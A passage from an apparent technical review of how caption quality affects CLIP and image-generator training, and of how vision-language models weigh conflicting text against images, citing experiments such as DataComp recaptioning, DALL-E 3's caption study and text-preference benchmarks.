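| All alt-text | 2.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% |
| All generated | 7.6% | 28.1% | 48.7% |
| Alt-text, top 30% by CLIP score | 5.1% | 27.3% | 57.8% |
| Alt-text for the top 30%, generated for the rest | 7.6% | 31.7% | 59.8% |

Replacing all the alt-text with model-written captions worked better than filtering it in the smallest pool, but was 9 points worse than filtering in the largest. Mixing alt-text with model-written captions beat filtering at every pool size, but the relative improvement in accuracy shrank from half in the smallest pool to about 3% in the largest.

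Generated captions helped more with retrieval. With 128 million pairs, the average score on two retrieval tests was 19.7% for filtered alt-text, 41.7% for generated captions and 38.0% for a mix of the two. One of the tests uses MS-COCO, which was also in BLIP2's training data, so the captioner had already been trained on captions in that style. On the other test, Flickr30K, the gains were still large at every dataset size.

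Nguyen and colleagues isolated the effect of captions by changing them while keeping the images the same. They took the images whose alt-text scored in the top 30% of the 128-million pool and replaced all of that alt-text with generated captions. ImageNet accuracy fell from 27.3% to 26.1%, while retrieval scores rose by more than half. This is probably because ImageNet tests specific names, such as dog breeds, which good alt-text often contains, while retrieval tests whole sentences about a scene, which captioners are trained to write.

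The team suggested that the benefit shrinks because choosing good images matters more in large pools and because generated text is less varied than web text. They measured variety by counting distinct three-word sequences, and the gap between generated and web text widened as the sample grew.

Other results support the explanation about variety. Fine-tuning BLIP2 on MS-COCO raised its score on a standard captioning test from 80.6 to 119.7, but reduced the number of distinct three-word sequences it used from 2.7 million to 2.0 million per million captions. A CLIP model trained on the fine-tuned model's captions reached 22.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 28.1% for one trained on the original BLIP2's captions. Making the original BLIP2 choose its words more predictably also lowered accuracy, to 21.2%. The captions that agree best with human ones are therefore not always the best training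 data.

A close match between image and caption isn't enough either. *SynthCLIP* (Hammoud, Itani and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write captions and an image generator to make pictures from them. A CLIP model trained on 8.8 million of these pairs reached 18.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 33.6% for one trained on the same number of real pairs from CC-12M. With 30 million generated pairs, accuracy rose to 30.5%, and the model beat the one trained on real pairs at finding images from captions. The artificial pictures may account for part of the gap, but as in DataComp, generated data did relatively better on retrieval than on classification.

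Captioning at this scale takes a lot of compute. Nguyen and colleagues used 4,740 A100 GPU-hours to caption the largest pool, about five times as much as for one training run, though other models can reuse the captions. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024) describes recaptioning all of DataComp-1B with a captioner built on Meta's language model. Because the new captions were long, the team raised the limit on CLIP's text input to 128 tokens, or word pieces. Training on the new captions improved retrieval and made image generators better at following complex prompts.

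### The DALL-E 3 caption experiment

Captions matter more directly to an image generator, because it learns to treat them as instructions. Generators commonly ignore words in a prompt or confuse their meaning, and in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023), Betker, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI blamed this on noisy captions. They pointed to captions that omit details such as positions, ordinary colors and visible text, and to irrelevant alt-text such as "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk" for a photo of a bathtub.

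Their captioner was a language model that also received the image's CLIP vector. After training on web pairs, it also rarely described details. The team therefore fine-tuned two versions, one on a small set of captions about the main subject only and one on long descriptions of the whole scene. For the bathtub image, the first version wrote "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor", while the second wrote a paragraph that mentioned three pendant lights and a potted plant.

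They then trained three identical generators on the same images, for a total of a billion training examples each:

- one with only the original captions
- one with 95% short rewritten captions
- one with 95% detailed rewritten captions

Each generator produced 50,000 images from captions it hadn't trained on, and the team averaged the images' CLIP scores, multiplied by 100. The scores against the original captions were about 27.1 for training on rewritten captions and 26.8 for training on the originals. Both generators trained on rewritten captions scored higher by a much wider margin when the images were compared with detailed captions.

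The wider margin is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same captioner generated the training and test text. CLIP scores are also a poor test of whether captions describe positions correctly, one of the details the team wanted included, because CLIP models mostly ignore position. But the short captions added little detail and still beat the originals, so part of the gain must come from removing wrong or irrelevant text.

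To find the best mixture, Betker and colleagues trained generators with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% detailed captions. The 65% version was so far behind that they stopped it midway, and among the rest, a higher share was always better. They chose 95% for DALL-E 3 and kept 5% original captions to prevent the generator from depending on the captioner's habits. For example, if every training caption began with "a" and ended with a period, the generator might do badly with prompts that didn't.

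DALL-E 3 worked best with prompts that resembled its training captions, so Betker and colleagues had GPT-4 expand users' prompts into detailed descriptions. On DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, a vision-language model judged 70.4% of DALL-E 3's images correct with the original prompts and 81.0% with the expanded ones. DALL-E 2, the previous version, scored 49.0% and 52.4%. DALL-E 3 had many other improvements, and Betker and colleagues warn against crediting the captions with the whole difference between the two models.

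### Long captions and short prompts

Zeng and colleagues measured how much an image generator depends on the length of its training captions. They gave each image in ImageNet-22K, a large version of ImageNet, a long and a short caption, and trained generators on different mixtures of the two. They tested the generators on GenEval, a set of short prompts for images of particular objects, using both the original prompts and versions that a language model had expanded into paragraphs.

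| Long captions in training | Score with short prompts | Score with expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The generator trained only on long captions did worst with short prompts and tied for the best score with expanded prompts. Repeating the short prompt 12 times raised the generator's score from 0.17 to 0.49. The repeats added no information, so prompt length alone caused much of the failure.

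The finished i1 model, released in June 2026, was trained only on long generated captions, with up to five per image. It has 3 billion parameters and performs about as well as leading generators on five tests. Mixing in original captions, which made up 5% of those used to train DALL-E 3, is evidently not essential, at least when a language model rewrites the prompts. Zeng and colleagues also compared captions from five vision-language models on the same images and found that the generators trained on them differed substantially.

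*Harnessing Caption Detailness for Data-Efficient Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that moderately detailed captions improved how well a generator followed prompts, but the most detailed ones could do worse, probably because they contained more invented content. The paper ranks correctness above detail, since a long wrong caption teaches a model more errors than a short one. It also found that choosing the longest captions doesn't reliably select those that cover most of the image.

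### How guidance strengthens a weak link

Better captions strengthen the link between words and pictures during training, and classifier-free guidance strengthens it during image generation. Guidance can remove most of the effect of random mismatches between captions and images. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) train a single network to predict with and without a prompt by blanking the captions of randomly chosen training examples.

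They explain guidance in terms of an implied classifier. Comparing how likely an image is with and without the prompt shows how strongly the image suggests that prompt. A guidance scale of s then favors images roughly in proportion to

p(image | prompt) × p(prompt | image)^(s − 1)

Suppose 20% of the raincoats in a dataset are yellow, but few captions mention color. A generator trained on it has learned only a weak link, so asking for a yellow raincoat raises the share of yellow ones from 20% to 30%. Guidance can turn this small preference into a strong one. It can do the same for a false link. Suppose another dataset has equal numbers of alpacas and llamas, and its captioner writes "llama" under 90% of the alpacas and 60% of the llamas. The formula gives:

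| Scale s | Yellow, when asked for a yellow raincoat | Alpacas, when asked for a llama |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 42% | 69% |
| 5 | 79% | 88% |
| 8 | 95% | 96% |

Real generators follow these numbers only loosely, but the example shows why guidance can compensate for incomplete captions but not correct wrong ones. Guidance favors the images that a word accompanies most reliably, whether or not the word is right. If the model hasn't linked a word to any images, the two predictions are the same and guidance has no effect.

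Guidance also makes images less varied, which limits how far builders can raise it. Detailed captions haven't removed the need for guidance. Zeng and colleagues used a guidance scale of 12 in their experiments with long captions.

### When slight corruption helps

Chen, Han and colleagues improved image generators by swapping up to 7.5% of the captions in CC-3M, which is odd if accurate captions are so useful. They trained more than 50 generators, and slight corruption also helped when they gave ImageNet photos wrong category labels or had GPT-4 alter captions so that they no longer fully fit their images. The benefit lasted after they fine-tuned the generators to follow outlines or region maps. GPT-4's partial errors are more realistic than swaps, but the procedure didn't tie particular errors to particular kinds of image, so the result doesn't extend to systematic caption errors.

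Their mathematical analysis suggests that the benefit depends on having little data. In their simplified model, each category has n training images with d dimensions, and a random change of size γ to the caption's vector stands in for corruption. The squared distance between generated and real images then falls by an amount that is at least proportional to

γ² d / n

as long as γ is no larger than about 1/√n. More images reduce both the benefit and the amount of corruption that the result covers. With 100 times as many images, the largest allowed γ is a tenth as large, and the guaranteed benefit is 10,000 times smaller.

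Chen and colleagues measured the gain from adding such random changes to correct captions using FID, a standard distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. FID improved from 9.44 to 6.91 for a generator trained on ImageNet and from 19.85 to 17.93 for one trained on CC-3M. It improved only from 23.59 to 22.91 for a model derived from Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on far more images. This smaller gain fits the analysis, although that model also differed in design.

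These results are compatible with DALL-E 3's. Rewriting captions supplies words that the generator needs to follow a prompt, and random caption changes reduce copying, so a developer can do both.

### Errors that a captioner repeats

In *Simplifying CLIP*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) added generated captions to CC-12M. In one example they printed, the photo's original caption described a "persian-tricolor cat playing with a ribbon". The generated caption was "a cat sitting on the ground next to a banana peel". A second caption from the same model also included a banana peel, and neither mentioned the breed. Generating several captions with one model may vary the wording without removing the error.

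Captioners also invent details that no picture could show. In Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the alt-text for an aerial photo of a house gave a street address, and BLIP2's caption gave a different one. BLIP2 described a car advertised as a 2003 model as a 2002 model, and another captioner described it as a 2001 model. These models add such details because their training captions included them, as in the beach-wedding example. Captioners fine-tuned on MS-COCO described the pool and the car's color instead. Their captions were more accurate but left out the model year.

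DALL-E 3 is the best-documented case of a captioner's errors reaching another model. Its captioner often invented the species of plants in botanical drawings, even when the name was printed on the page, and made similar errors with birds. DALL-E 3 was then unreliable at drawing named species. It also handled phrases like "to the left of" and "behind" poorly, and the captioner was unreliable at describing where objects were. Betker and colleagues attribute both problems to the captions. They didn't train a generator with these errors corrected, and rare species and spatial relations are hard to learn anyway, so it is unknown how much the captions contributed.

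A captioner can also make an existing error more common. In the earlier example, sellers wrote "llama" under 700 of 1,000 alpaca photos. A captioner that learns from these pairs and always writes the most likely word will put "llama" under all 1,000, replacing the 300 correct captions. If it instead chose words in proportion to their probability, the error rate would stay at 70%. A CLIP model that has learned the same association would not filter out the wrong captions at the scoring step.

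The other main loss when a model rewrites captions is names. Stable Diffusion learned what public figures look like from captions that named them, and a generator trained only on descriptions such as "a man in a dark suit" could not learn this. Removing names might be welcome for private individuals, but rewriting also removes the names of landmarks, products and species.

Rewritten captions may also make a generator's images more uniform, though the evidence is indirect. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) tested whether generated images could replace real ones as training data for classifiers. Recent generators followed prompts well, but many produced a narrow range of images when prompted with only a category name. Detailed captions of real photos widened the range. A generator trained on paragraph-long captions may add the same details to a short prompt each time, but strong guidance could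 also produce this pattern, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Revising alt-text instead of discarding it

Several methods are designed to keep the names from the original captions. The simplest, used by Liu and colleagues, is to keep both texts and pick the original caption or a generated one at random during training. For the cat photo, the model sometimes trains on the caption that identifies the cat as Persian and sometimes on one that mentions the banana peel next to it.

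Other methods combine the two texts. Hammoud and colleagues describe VeCLIP and CapsFusion, which caption the image and then use a language model to supply detail and knowledge missing from the generated caption. They contrast these with LaCLIP, in which a language model rewrites the original caption without using the image. LaCLIP produces more varied wording, but it can't detect a mismatched caption, such as "stainless steel garlic press" paired with an image of a raincoat, and it may add false details.

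*Nucleus-Image* (2026), which describes a recent image generator, decides what to do with each web caption by its CLIP-based score:

| Score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above 0.65 | Keep the web caption |
| 0.30 to 0.65 | Write an improved caption from the image and the web caption |
| Below 0.30 | Replace the web caption |

The team set these thresholds using human-labeled pairs. The scores seem to be on a different scale from LAION's, where even the best-matched pairs rarely come near 0.65. The dataset can hold several captions per image, each tagged with its source, so a builder who finds a fault in one captioner can remove only that captioner's captions.

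This method still inherits CLIP's mistakes. It might keep "Fluffy llama in a field" for a photo of an alpaca and replace "Goatskin butter churn" with "a leather bag hanging from three poles", losing the rare name that made the pair valuable.

The outcome for the middle group depends on how much weight the captioner gives to the old text. If it gives too little, it drops "Harlow" along with "Free Delivery". If it gives too much, it could copy a wrong brand or species into the new caption, which could still score high enough to pass because the rest is accurate.

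## How models weigh text against an image when the two disagree

A captioner that revises alt-text will sometimes receive text that contradicts the photo, as will a vision-language model that answers questions about a product using its photo and shop listing. Whether the output follows the text or the image depends partly on how much weight the model gives text. Researchers study this by deliberately pairing images with text that contradicts them.

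### The standard test

A typical test item has a question, an image that supports one answer and a short passage that supports another. For the Harlow photo, the question might be "What color is the jacket?" and the passage "The woman on the pier is wearing a red jacket". A model has followed the image if it answers "yellow" and the passage if it answers "red".

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, turned the outcome into a number. They asked each model every question with the image alone, with the passage alone and with both. They kept the items for which the first two answers differed, and counted which of these the model repeated when it had both sources:

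text preference ratio = passage answers / (passage answers + image answers)

If 60 of a model's answers match the passage, 20 match the image and 20 match neither, the ratio is 60/80, or 75%. The ratio excludes answers that match neither, so it can be low even if the passage often leads the model to give such answers.

### Ten models and four tasks

Deng and colleagues tested models on 5,500 questions about everyday photos (VQAv2), scanned documents (DocVQA), math problems with figures (MathVista) and screenshots of web pages whose brand the model had to name. Each question came in three versions: one with matching text that supported the right answer, one with corrupted text that supported a wrong answer, and one with irrelevant text taken at random from Wikipedia.

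GPT-4o wrote the matching and corrupted passages for the first three tasks. For the web pages, the matching text came from the page's own code, and the corrupted version added a made-up brand, as in "The official webpage of MobrisPremier". The prompts included a warning that the text might contain errors.

The table gives the text preference ratio, first with matching text and then with corrupted text:

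| Model | Photos, matching | Photos, corrupted | Documents, corrupted | Math, corrupted | Brands, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 50% | 10% | 3% | 29% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 27% | 18% | 49% | 1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13% | 29% | 37% | 70% | 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 52% | 52% | 80% | 7% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 88% | 59% | 57% | 61% | 60% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 79% | 68% | 83% | 68% | 23% |
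| Phi-3.5 | 80% | 74% | 41% | 80% | 50% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 86% | 74% | 87% | 81% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku | 87% | 83% | 48% | 77% | 6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 86% | 88% | 84% | 59% |

On everyday photos with corrupted text, the ratio ranged from about 10% for Claude Sonnet to 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. Corrupted text lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 79.5% to 28.7%, while Claude Sonnet's rose from 66.9% to 68.2%. Deng and colleagues called the general pattern "blind faith in text".

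When the text is correct and the model's image-only answer differs from it, following the text is usually the better choice. Ideally, a model would therefore have a high ratio with matching text and a low one with corrupted text. GPT-4o came fairly close, with 69% for matching text and 27% for corrupted text. LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed both kinds of text equally often.

Qwen2-VL-7B's results show the weakness of the ratio. The model followed the corrupted text in only 29% of the cases the ratio counts, yet its accuracy on photos fell from 85.5% to 50.8%. Many of its answers probably matched neither source.

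The low ratios for brands may be partly due to the test material. In one example from Deng and colleagues, the page's text still contains the name "Adobe" after the made-up brand, so the text also partly supports the right answer.

Irrelevant text changed accuracy on photos by at most about four points. But when a Wikipedia passage replaced the text of a web page, LLaVA-NeXT-7B named the right brand 16.3% of the time, down from 78.6% with the screenshot alone. The made-up brand caused a smaller drop.

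### Instructions, size, order and certainty

Deng and colleagues then varied the conditions, mostly with the photo questions:

- **Instructions.** Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average ratio only from 16.8% to 14.2%.
- **Model size.** With corrupted text, the ratio fell from 86% to 74% to 68% as LLaVA-NeXT grew from 7 to 13 to 34 billion parameters. The gap between matching and corrupted text was about 12 points in both larger models, so the largest was no better at telling them apart.
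- **Relevance.** Wikipedia passages that shared more words with the question attracted more text-based answers, even though they were no help in answering it.
- **Order.** Phi-3.5 followed the text more often when the text came before the image.
- **Certainty.** Models tended to follow the passage when they were confident of their passage-only answer and unsure of their image-only answer, and the reverse. When they were unsure of both, they often gave some other answer.

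The last result fits badly with the word "blind", because it means that a model's choice depends on how much each source tells it.

### Newer models

All ten models date from 2024. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4. They gave each model two passages that supported different wrong answers, one as ordinary text and the other as a picture of text. Their score runs from −100 (always the text) to +100 (always the picture):

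score = 100 × (picture answers − text answers) / (picture answers + text answers)

They used two question sets. In ConflictQA, the two passages are written separately, and in NQ-Swap they differ in little more than the answer.

| Model | ConflictQA, picture first | ConflictQA, text first | NQ-Swap, picture first | NQ-Swap, text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79 | +85 | +4 | +19 |
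| GPT-5.4 | +2 | +63 | +4 | +7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69 | +74 | +33 | +30 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93 | +59 | −47 | +22 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | −95 | −95 | −79 | −76 |

The two newer commercial models favored the image, while LLaVA favored the text. Reversing the order of the text and image changed the preferred source in 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and 6 on NQ-Swap. Many of the open models followed whichever source came last, but Phi-3.5 followed the text more when the text came first, so there is evidently no general rule about order. The images were pictures of text passages, so the scores may not carry over to photographs of objects such as jackets.

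Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, made one source harder to read and measured how far a model's answers shifted toward the other. They blurred the image and added visual noise, or deleted and replaced characters in the text. One test paired a picture of a written arithmetic problem with the text of a different problem, and another paired a chart with a written report that gave a different figure.

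The results went in opposite directions. With arithmetic, five of six open models reacted more strongly to damaged text than to a damaged picture. With charts, all six reacted more strongly to a damaged picture. For example, the log-odds between the two answers of one model, Idefics3-8B, typically shifted as follows:

| | Damaged picture | Damaged text |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.75 toward the text | 4.84 toward the picture |
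| Charts | 7.38 toward the text | 4.48 toward the picture |

GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash showed the same pattern with charts, and GPT-5.6-Luna also showed it with arithmetic. Replacing the charts with pictures of plain tables didn't change the direction of the pattern, so bars and axes don't fully explain it. The two tests also differ in other ways, and a given level of blur may remove more information than the same nominal level of damage to text.

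### A rule for combining the sources

These results vary too much to fit a single label such as "trusts text". In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) looked for a rule that predicts when a model will follow the text and when it will follow the image. They took one from research on human perception, where people combine sight with touch or hearing and rely less on a sense when its signal is poor.

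They worked in four steps:

1. They collected 2,765 questions, each with an image and a passage that support different answers. For documents and everyday photos they reused the corrupted passages from Deng and colleagues, and for a third set, RealworldQA, a language model wrote new ones.
2. They blurred each image to six degrees, from none to severe, and replaced between 0% and 100% of the words in each passage with random words. Every combination gives 36 versions of each question.
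3. For each version, they computed s, the logarithm of the odds between the passage's answer and the image's answer. A positive s favors the passage, a negative s favors the image, and 0 is a tie.
4. They measured the same log-odds with the question alone, with only the passage, and with only the image. The first is the model's prior, or what it would guess without evidence. Subtracting the prior from the other two gives the evidence from the text, eT, and from the image, eV.

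Suppose the two sources are independent evidence about the answer. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds from each source, which means that the log-odds add up: s = eT + eV + prior. Barua and colleagues allowed for a bias toward either source by giving each a weight:

s = bT · eT + bV · eV + prior

The weights bT and bV are constant for a given model and question set, while the evidence varies with the question and the amount of blur.

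Take the raincoat, with invented numbers. The false passage alone gives eT = 4, which means odds of about 55 to 1 for "red". The photo alone gives eV = −2, or odds of about 7 to 1 for "yellow". The weights are bT = 0.8 and bV = 1.3, and the prior is 0. Then

s = 0.8 × 4 + 1.3 × (−2) + 0 = 3.2 − 2.6 = 0.6

and the preference for the passage's answer is

1 / (1 + e^−0.6) ≈ 65%

The model favors "red" even though it gives the image more weight, because the passage provides twice as much evidence. Changing only the quality of the photo gives:

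| Photo | eV | Preference for "yellow", photo alone | s with both | Preference for "red", both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper | −3 | 95% | −0.7 | 33% |
| As above | −2 | 88% | 0.6 | 65% |
| Blurrier | −1 | 73% | 1.9 | 87% |

When given only the photo, the model answers "yellow" in all three rows, so a test of image-only accuracy would show no change. When it is also given the passage, its answer changes from "yellow" to "red".

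In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that blurring images made Qwen3-VL-8B follow conflicting text more often. Heavy blur lowered the model's accuracy from 85% to 65% when it had only the image. When it also had conflicting text, the same blur cut image-based answers from 47% to 3% and raised text-based answers from 42% to 85%.

### How well the rule predicts

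Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on versions with at most one source degraded, then used them to predict s for new questions with both sources degraded. Averaged over the three question sets, R², the share of variation explained, ranged from 0.69 for Gemma3-4B to 0.86 for GLM-4.6V-Flash. The other two models were Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3.5-4B.

They compared the rule with four others:

| Rule | R² across the four models |
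|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source and ignore the other | 0.45–0.61 |
| Add the evidence, with both weights fixed at 1 | 0.48–0.72 |
| Add the evidence, with fitted weights | 0.69–0.86 |
| The same, but each source can change the other's weight | 0.69–0.86 |
| The same as the third, with a weight for the prior and a constant | 0.69–0.87 |

The models evidently blend the two sources. A model that always followed the more confident source (first row) would also switch from image to text as the image got blurrier, but this rule predicts the measurements much less well. The extra terms in the last two rows barely improve the predictions, so a simple sum is a good description.

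In a harder test, Barua and colleagues checked whether the weights hold up under other kinds of damage. They blacked out random pixels instead of blurring the image, and had a language model rewrite each passage so that it supported its answer less and less. For a question about a skier's equipment, the passages went from a clearly visible "Rossignol" to partial lettering, then to "well-known French winter sports gear", and finally to no brand information. They measured the evidence again but kept the old weights, and R² stayed within 0.021 of what newly fitted weights achieved. This is good evidence that the weights describe the model and not just its reaction to blur.

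### Reinterpreting blind faith in text

With undamaged inputs, the average evidence from the text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as that from the image for every model and question set, largely because of how researchers build such tests. A passage like "The woman on the pier is wearing a red jacket" gives its answer outright, while the model has to work out the image's answer from pixels. A high text preference ratio can therefore occur because the passages are strong evidence, because the model weights text heavily, or both.

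The ratio of the fitted weights, bT/bV, measures text weight more directly than the text preference ratio because it leaves out the strength of the evidence. It was between 0.56 and 0.68 for Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, so both gave images more weight than text. It was between 0.96 and 1.27 for Gemma3-4B and between 1.06 and 1.45 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

Here are the averages for Qwen3.5-4B:

| Questions | eT | eV | bT | bV | Text's contribution | Image's contribution |
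|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4.36 | −3.03 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 2.36 | −2.48 |
| Everyday photos | 6.13 | −3.01 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 2.61 | −2.28 |
| RealworldQA | 4.77 | −1.65 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 2.27 | −1.17 |

The model gives images more weight than text throughout. Even so, the two have nearly equal influence on its answers about documents, and text clearly has more influence on RealworldQA, where the images provide about half as much evidence. Someone who saw only its RealworldQA answers might conclude that it trusts text too much.

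All the weights in the table are below 1, so each source moves the answer less when the other is present than it does alone. Noisy measurements may explain part of this reduction, since fitting the rule to averages over many questions gives weights closer to 1.

These findings weaken the claim of blind faith but don't refute it. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did give text extra weight, especially on everyday photos. Barua and colleagues also didn't test LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the model with the most extreme ratios. From the photos alone, it answered 79.5% of Deng and colleagues' questions correctly, compared with 66.9% for Claude Sonnet, so poorer vision doesn't obviously explain why it followed corrupted text so much more often. It may give text a high weight, but accuracy doesn't measure a model's confidence, and only separate measurements of eT and eV would show whether it does.

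The same measurements could help explain the reversal that Ghosh and colleagues found between arithmetic and charts. If blur removes more evidence from a chart than from large printed text, a model with fixed weights would react more strongly to blurred charts. The reversal remained after they adjusted for how much each kind of damage reduced accuracy. However, as the raincoat example shows, evidence can weaken a lot before accuracy falls.

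The rule has been tested only on small open-weight models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. Applying it requires a model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide, and it predicts those probabilities rather than written answers. When Barua and colleagues let the models reason and then choose between the two answers, the choice agreed with the sign of s in 75% to 82% of the cases in which the model chose consistently. Barua and colleagues also always put the image before the passage, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the weights could change if the passage came first.

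The passages are artificial too. Each is short, addresses the detail being asked about and gives one wrong answer. Alt-text such as "Harlow Women's Waterproof Jacket - Free Delivery" seldom contradicts a photo so directly. Its eT would probably be near zero for most questions about the picture, so a model with a high text weight could still describe the jacket correctly.

### Models that lean toward the image

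In *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to make the text and the image equally easy to use. They wrote passages that fit the general scene in a photo but contradict it on one point, and kept 2,000 items that even weak models could answer from either source alone. Every model they tested was right more than 95% of the time when given just one source. They then offered the text's answer and the image's answer as options, in both orders, and counted a choice only if the model made it both times.

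Most of the 20 models still favored text. LLaVA-1.5-7B followed the image in 13.4% of the cases where it followed either source. The Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 families leaned toward the image, though only slightly in the samples the team also checked by hand. In a sample of 100 items, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the image 56% of the time and InternVL3-14B 52%. Within each family, larger models followed the image more often, as in Deng and colleagues' test.

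High accuracy with one source doesn't guarantee that the image and the text provide equally strong evidence, because a model can be correct whether it gives the right answer a probability of 70% or 99.9%. The text may therefore still have been the stronger source in many items.

The image-leaning result also depends on the test. Pan and colleagues found that their Qwen2.5 model gave 33% image-based and 55% text-based answers, and their InternVL3 model 30% and 57%. These models were right about 83% of the time with the image alone, so the questions or the answer format must have been harder than in Zhang and colleagues' test. Qwen2-VL-7B chose the image's answer for only 15% of the items in Zhang and colleagues' test, but it mostly followed the image in Deng and colleagues' photo test, where the prompt warned of errors in the text.

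*Grounding on Request* (2026) makes the same point with a single set of models. Gemma-3-4B and two Qwen3.5 models all favored text on one benchmark of conflicting pairs, but both Qwen models favored the image on two others. Anyone quoting a model's preference should therefore check which questions were used to measure it.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ten models' preferences between text and image with their average scores on seven ordinary visual benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.964. Better vision could cause this by making the evidence from images stronger, without changing how models weigh text against images. Newer models may also have had better training in every respect.

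### Components that affect which source wins

Researchers have also looked for the parts of the models involved in weighing text against images. Much of this work concerns attention heads, which control how much each position in the input contributes to the processing at another position. Zhang and colleagues examined two models and found that the share of attention going to the image rose and fell with the tendency to follow it. This is only a correlation, so they also intervened.

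Researchers gave a model the same items twice, once with an instruction to use the text and once with an instruction to use the image. The average difference between the model's internal states in the two cases gave them a direction representing "use the text". Subtracting a multiple of this direction while Qwen2-VL-7B wrote its answer raised the share of answers based on the image from 15% to 48%. A written instruction alone raised it to 32%, a much larger effect than instructions had on the same model in Deng and colleagues' test.

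Pan and colleagues traced the choice between image and text to individual attention heads. They ran a model with the image alone, with the text alone and with both. They then copied one head's output from the image-only run into the combined run and measured how far the answer moved toward the image. They did the same with the text-only run, measuring movement toward the text. A head scored highly only if it moved the answer in the expected direction both times. Ten items were enough to find the same few heads that stood out when they used many.

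To make a model rely on a chosen source, they changed these heads' attention scores:

new score = old score + αc for the chosen source
new score = old score − αc for the other source

Here α sets the overall strength, and c is larger for heads with more influence. The model turns scores into attention by raising e to each score, so the change multiplies the chosen source's attention, relative to the other's, by e^(2αc), or about 2.7 when αc = 0.5. The intervention could push answers toward either source, which is strong evidence that these heads affect the outcome, though other parts may also be involved.

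In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts between an image and what a model learned in training, without adding any false text. One of their images shows a wolf howling at the sun. Models complete "The wolf is howling at the" with "moon" when they have only the text, but adding the image makes "sun" more likely. Across more than 400 such images, the usual completion was more likely than the one that fit the image only 27% of the time in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 24% in Gemma3-12B.

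The 20 attention heads that most favored the usual completion and the 20 that most favored the image were nearly all in the later layers. Strengthening the first group's attention to text and weakening the second group's attention to the image raised the share of usual completions in LLaVA-NeXT-7B to 74%, and the opposite change lowered it to 16%. Reducing the second group's attention to the image had no effect on performance in an ordinary test of which objects are in a picture, so these heads don't seem necessary for vision in general.

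LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed corrupted passages more than any other model in Deng and colleagues' photo test, but here it usually followed the image rather than what it had learned. So a model that gives heavy weight to text doesn't necessarily stick to its learned associations, and one that has learned to call alpacas llamas might readily follow a correct passage.

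## Whether training data sets how far a model trusts text

The rule for combining text and images includes a weight for each source but doesn't specify what determines the weights. Barua and colleagues note that models differ in ways the rule can't yet predict. One hypothesis is that a model learns during training how reliable text is and later weights text accordingly. A model trained on noisy captions would then trust text less than one trained on cleaner captions.

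No published study appears to have varied the noise in pretraining captions and then measured how heavily the model weights text. The evidence comes from a calculation and from experiments on related questions, most of which used text-only models.

### What a perfect learner would do

Suppose a question has k possible answers and the text beside an image gives a wrong one at rate h, with the errors spread evenly over the other k − 1 answers. The text beside a photo of a raincoat calls it red. If the coat is red, the probability of that text is 1 − h. If the coat is yellow, the probability is h / (k − 1). The text therefore supplies these odds for "red" over "yellow":

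(1 − h) / (h / (k − 1)) = (1 − h)(k − 1) / h

With ten possible colors, the odds are 0.7 × 9 / 0.3, or 21 to 1, if the text is wrong 30% of the time, and 171 to 1 if it is wrong 5% of the time.

The same formula applies to the image. If a model misreads colors 15% of the time, a photo of a yellow coat supplies odds of 51 to 1 for "yellow" over "red". Dividing one set of odds by the other shows which answer wins:

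| Text wrong in training | Odds for "red" from the text | Probability of "red" with both sources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 to 1 | 15% |
| 30% | 21 to 1 | 29% |
| 15% | 51 to 1 | 50% |
| 5% | 171 to 1 | 77% |
| 1% | 891 to 1 | 95% |

When text and image conflict, the model's answer switches from following one to following the other at the point where they are equally reliable. Cleaning the captions should therefore make a model easier to mislead with a false statement, unless it improves the model's vision as much as it improves the reliability of the text.

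This prediction assumes that errors are spread evenly and are unrelated to the image. Systematic errors would have a different effect. If 30% of the captions for alpacas and for llamas are wrong, and the wrong ones always name the other animal, the word "llama" favors a llama over an alpaca by odds of only 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. A perfect learner would then distrust text about these two animals but still trust text about raincoats.

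The effect might also appear as a lower eT, Barua and colleagues' term for the evidence from the text, because a learner that expects errors in text will be less confident in its answer even when it has only the text. The fitted weight bT can stay unchanged, so a study that compared only the fitted weights could miss the effect completely.

### Captions are rarely used as evidence

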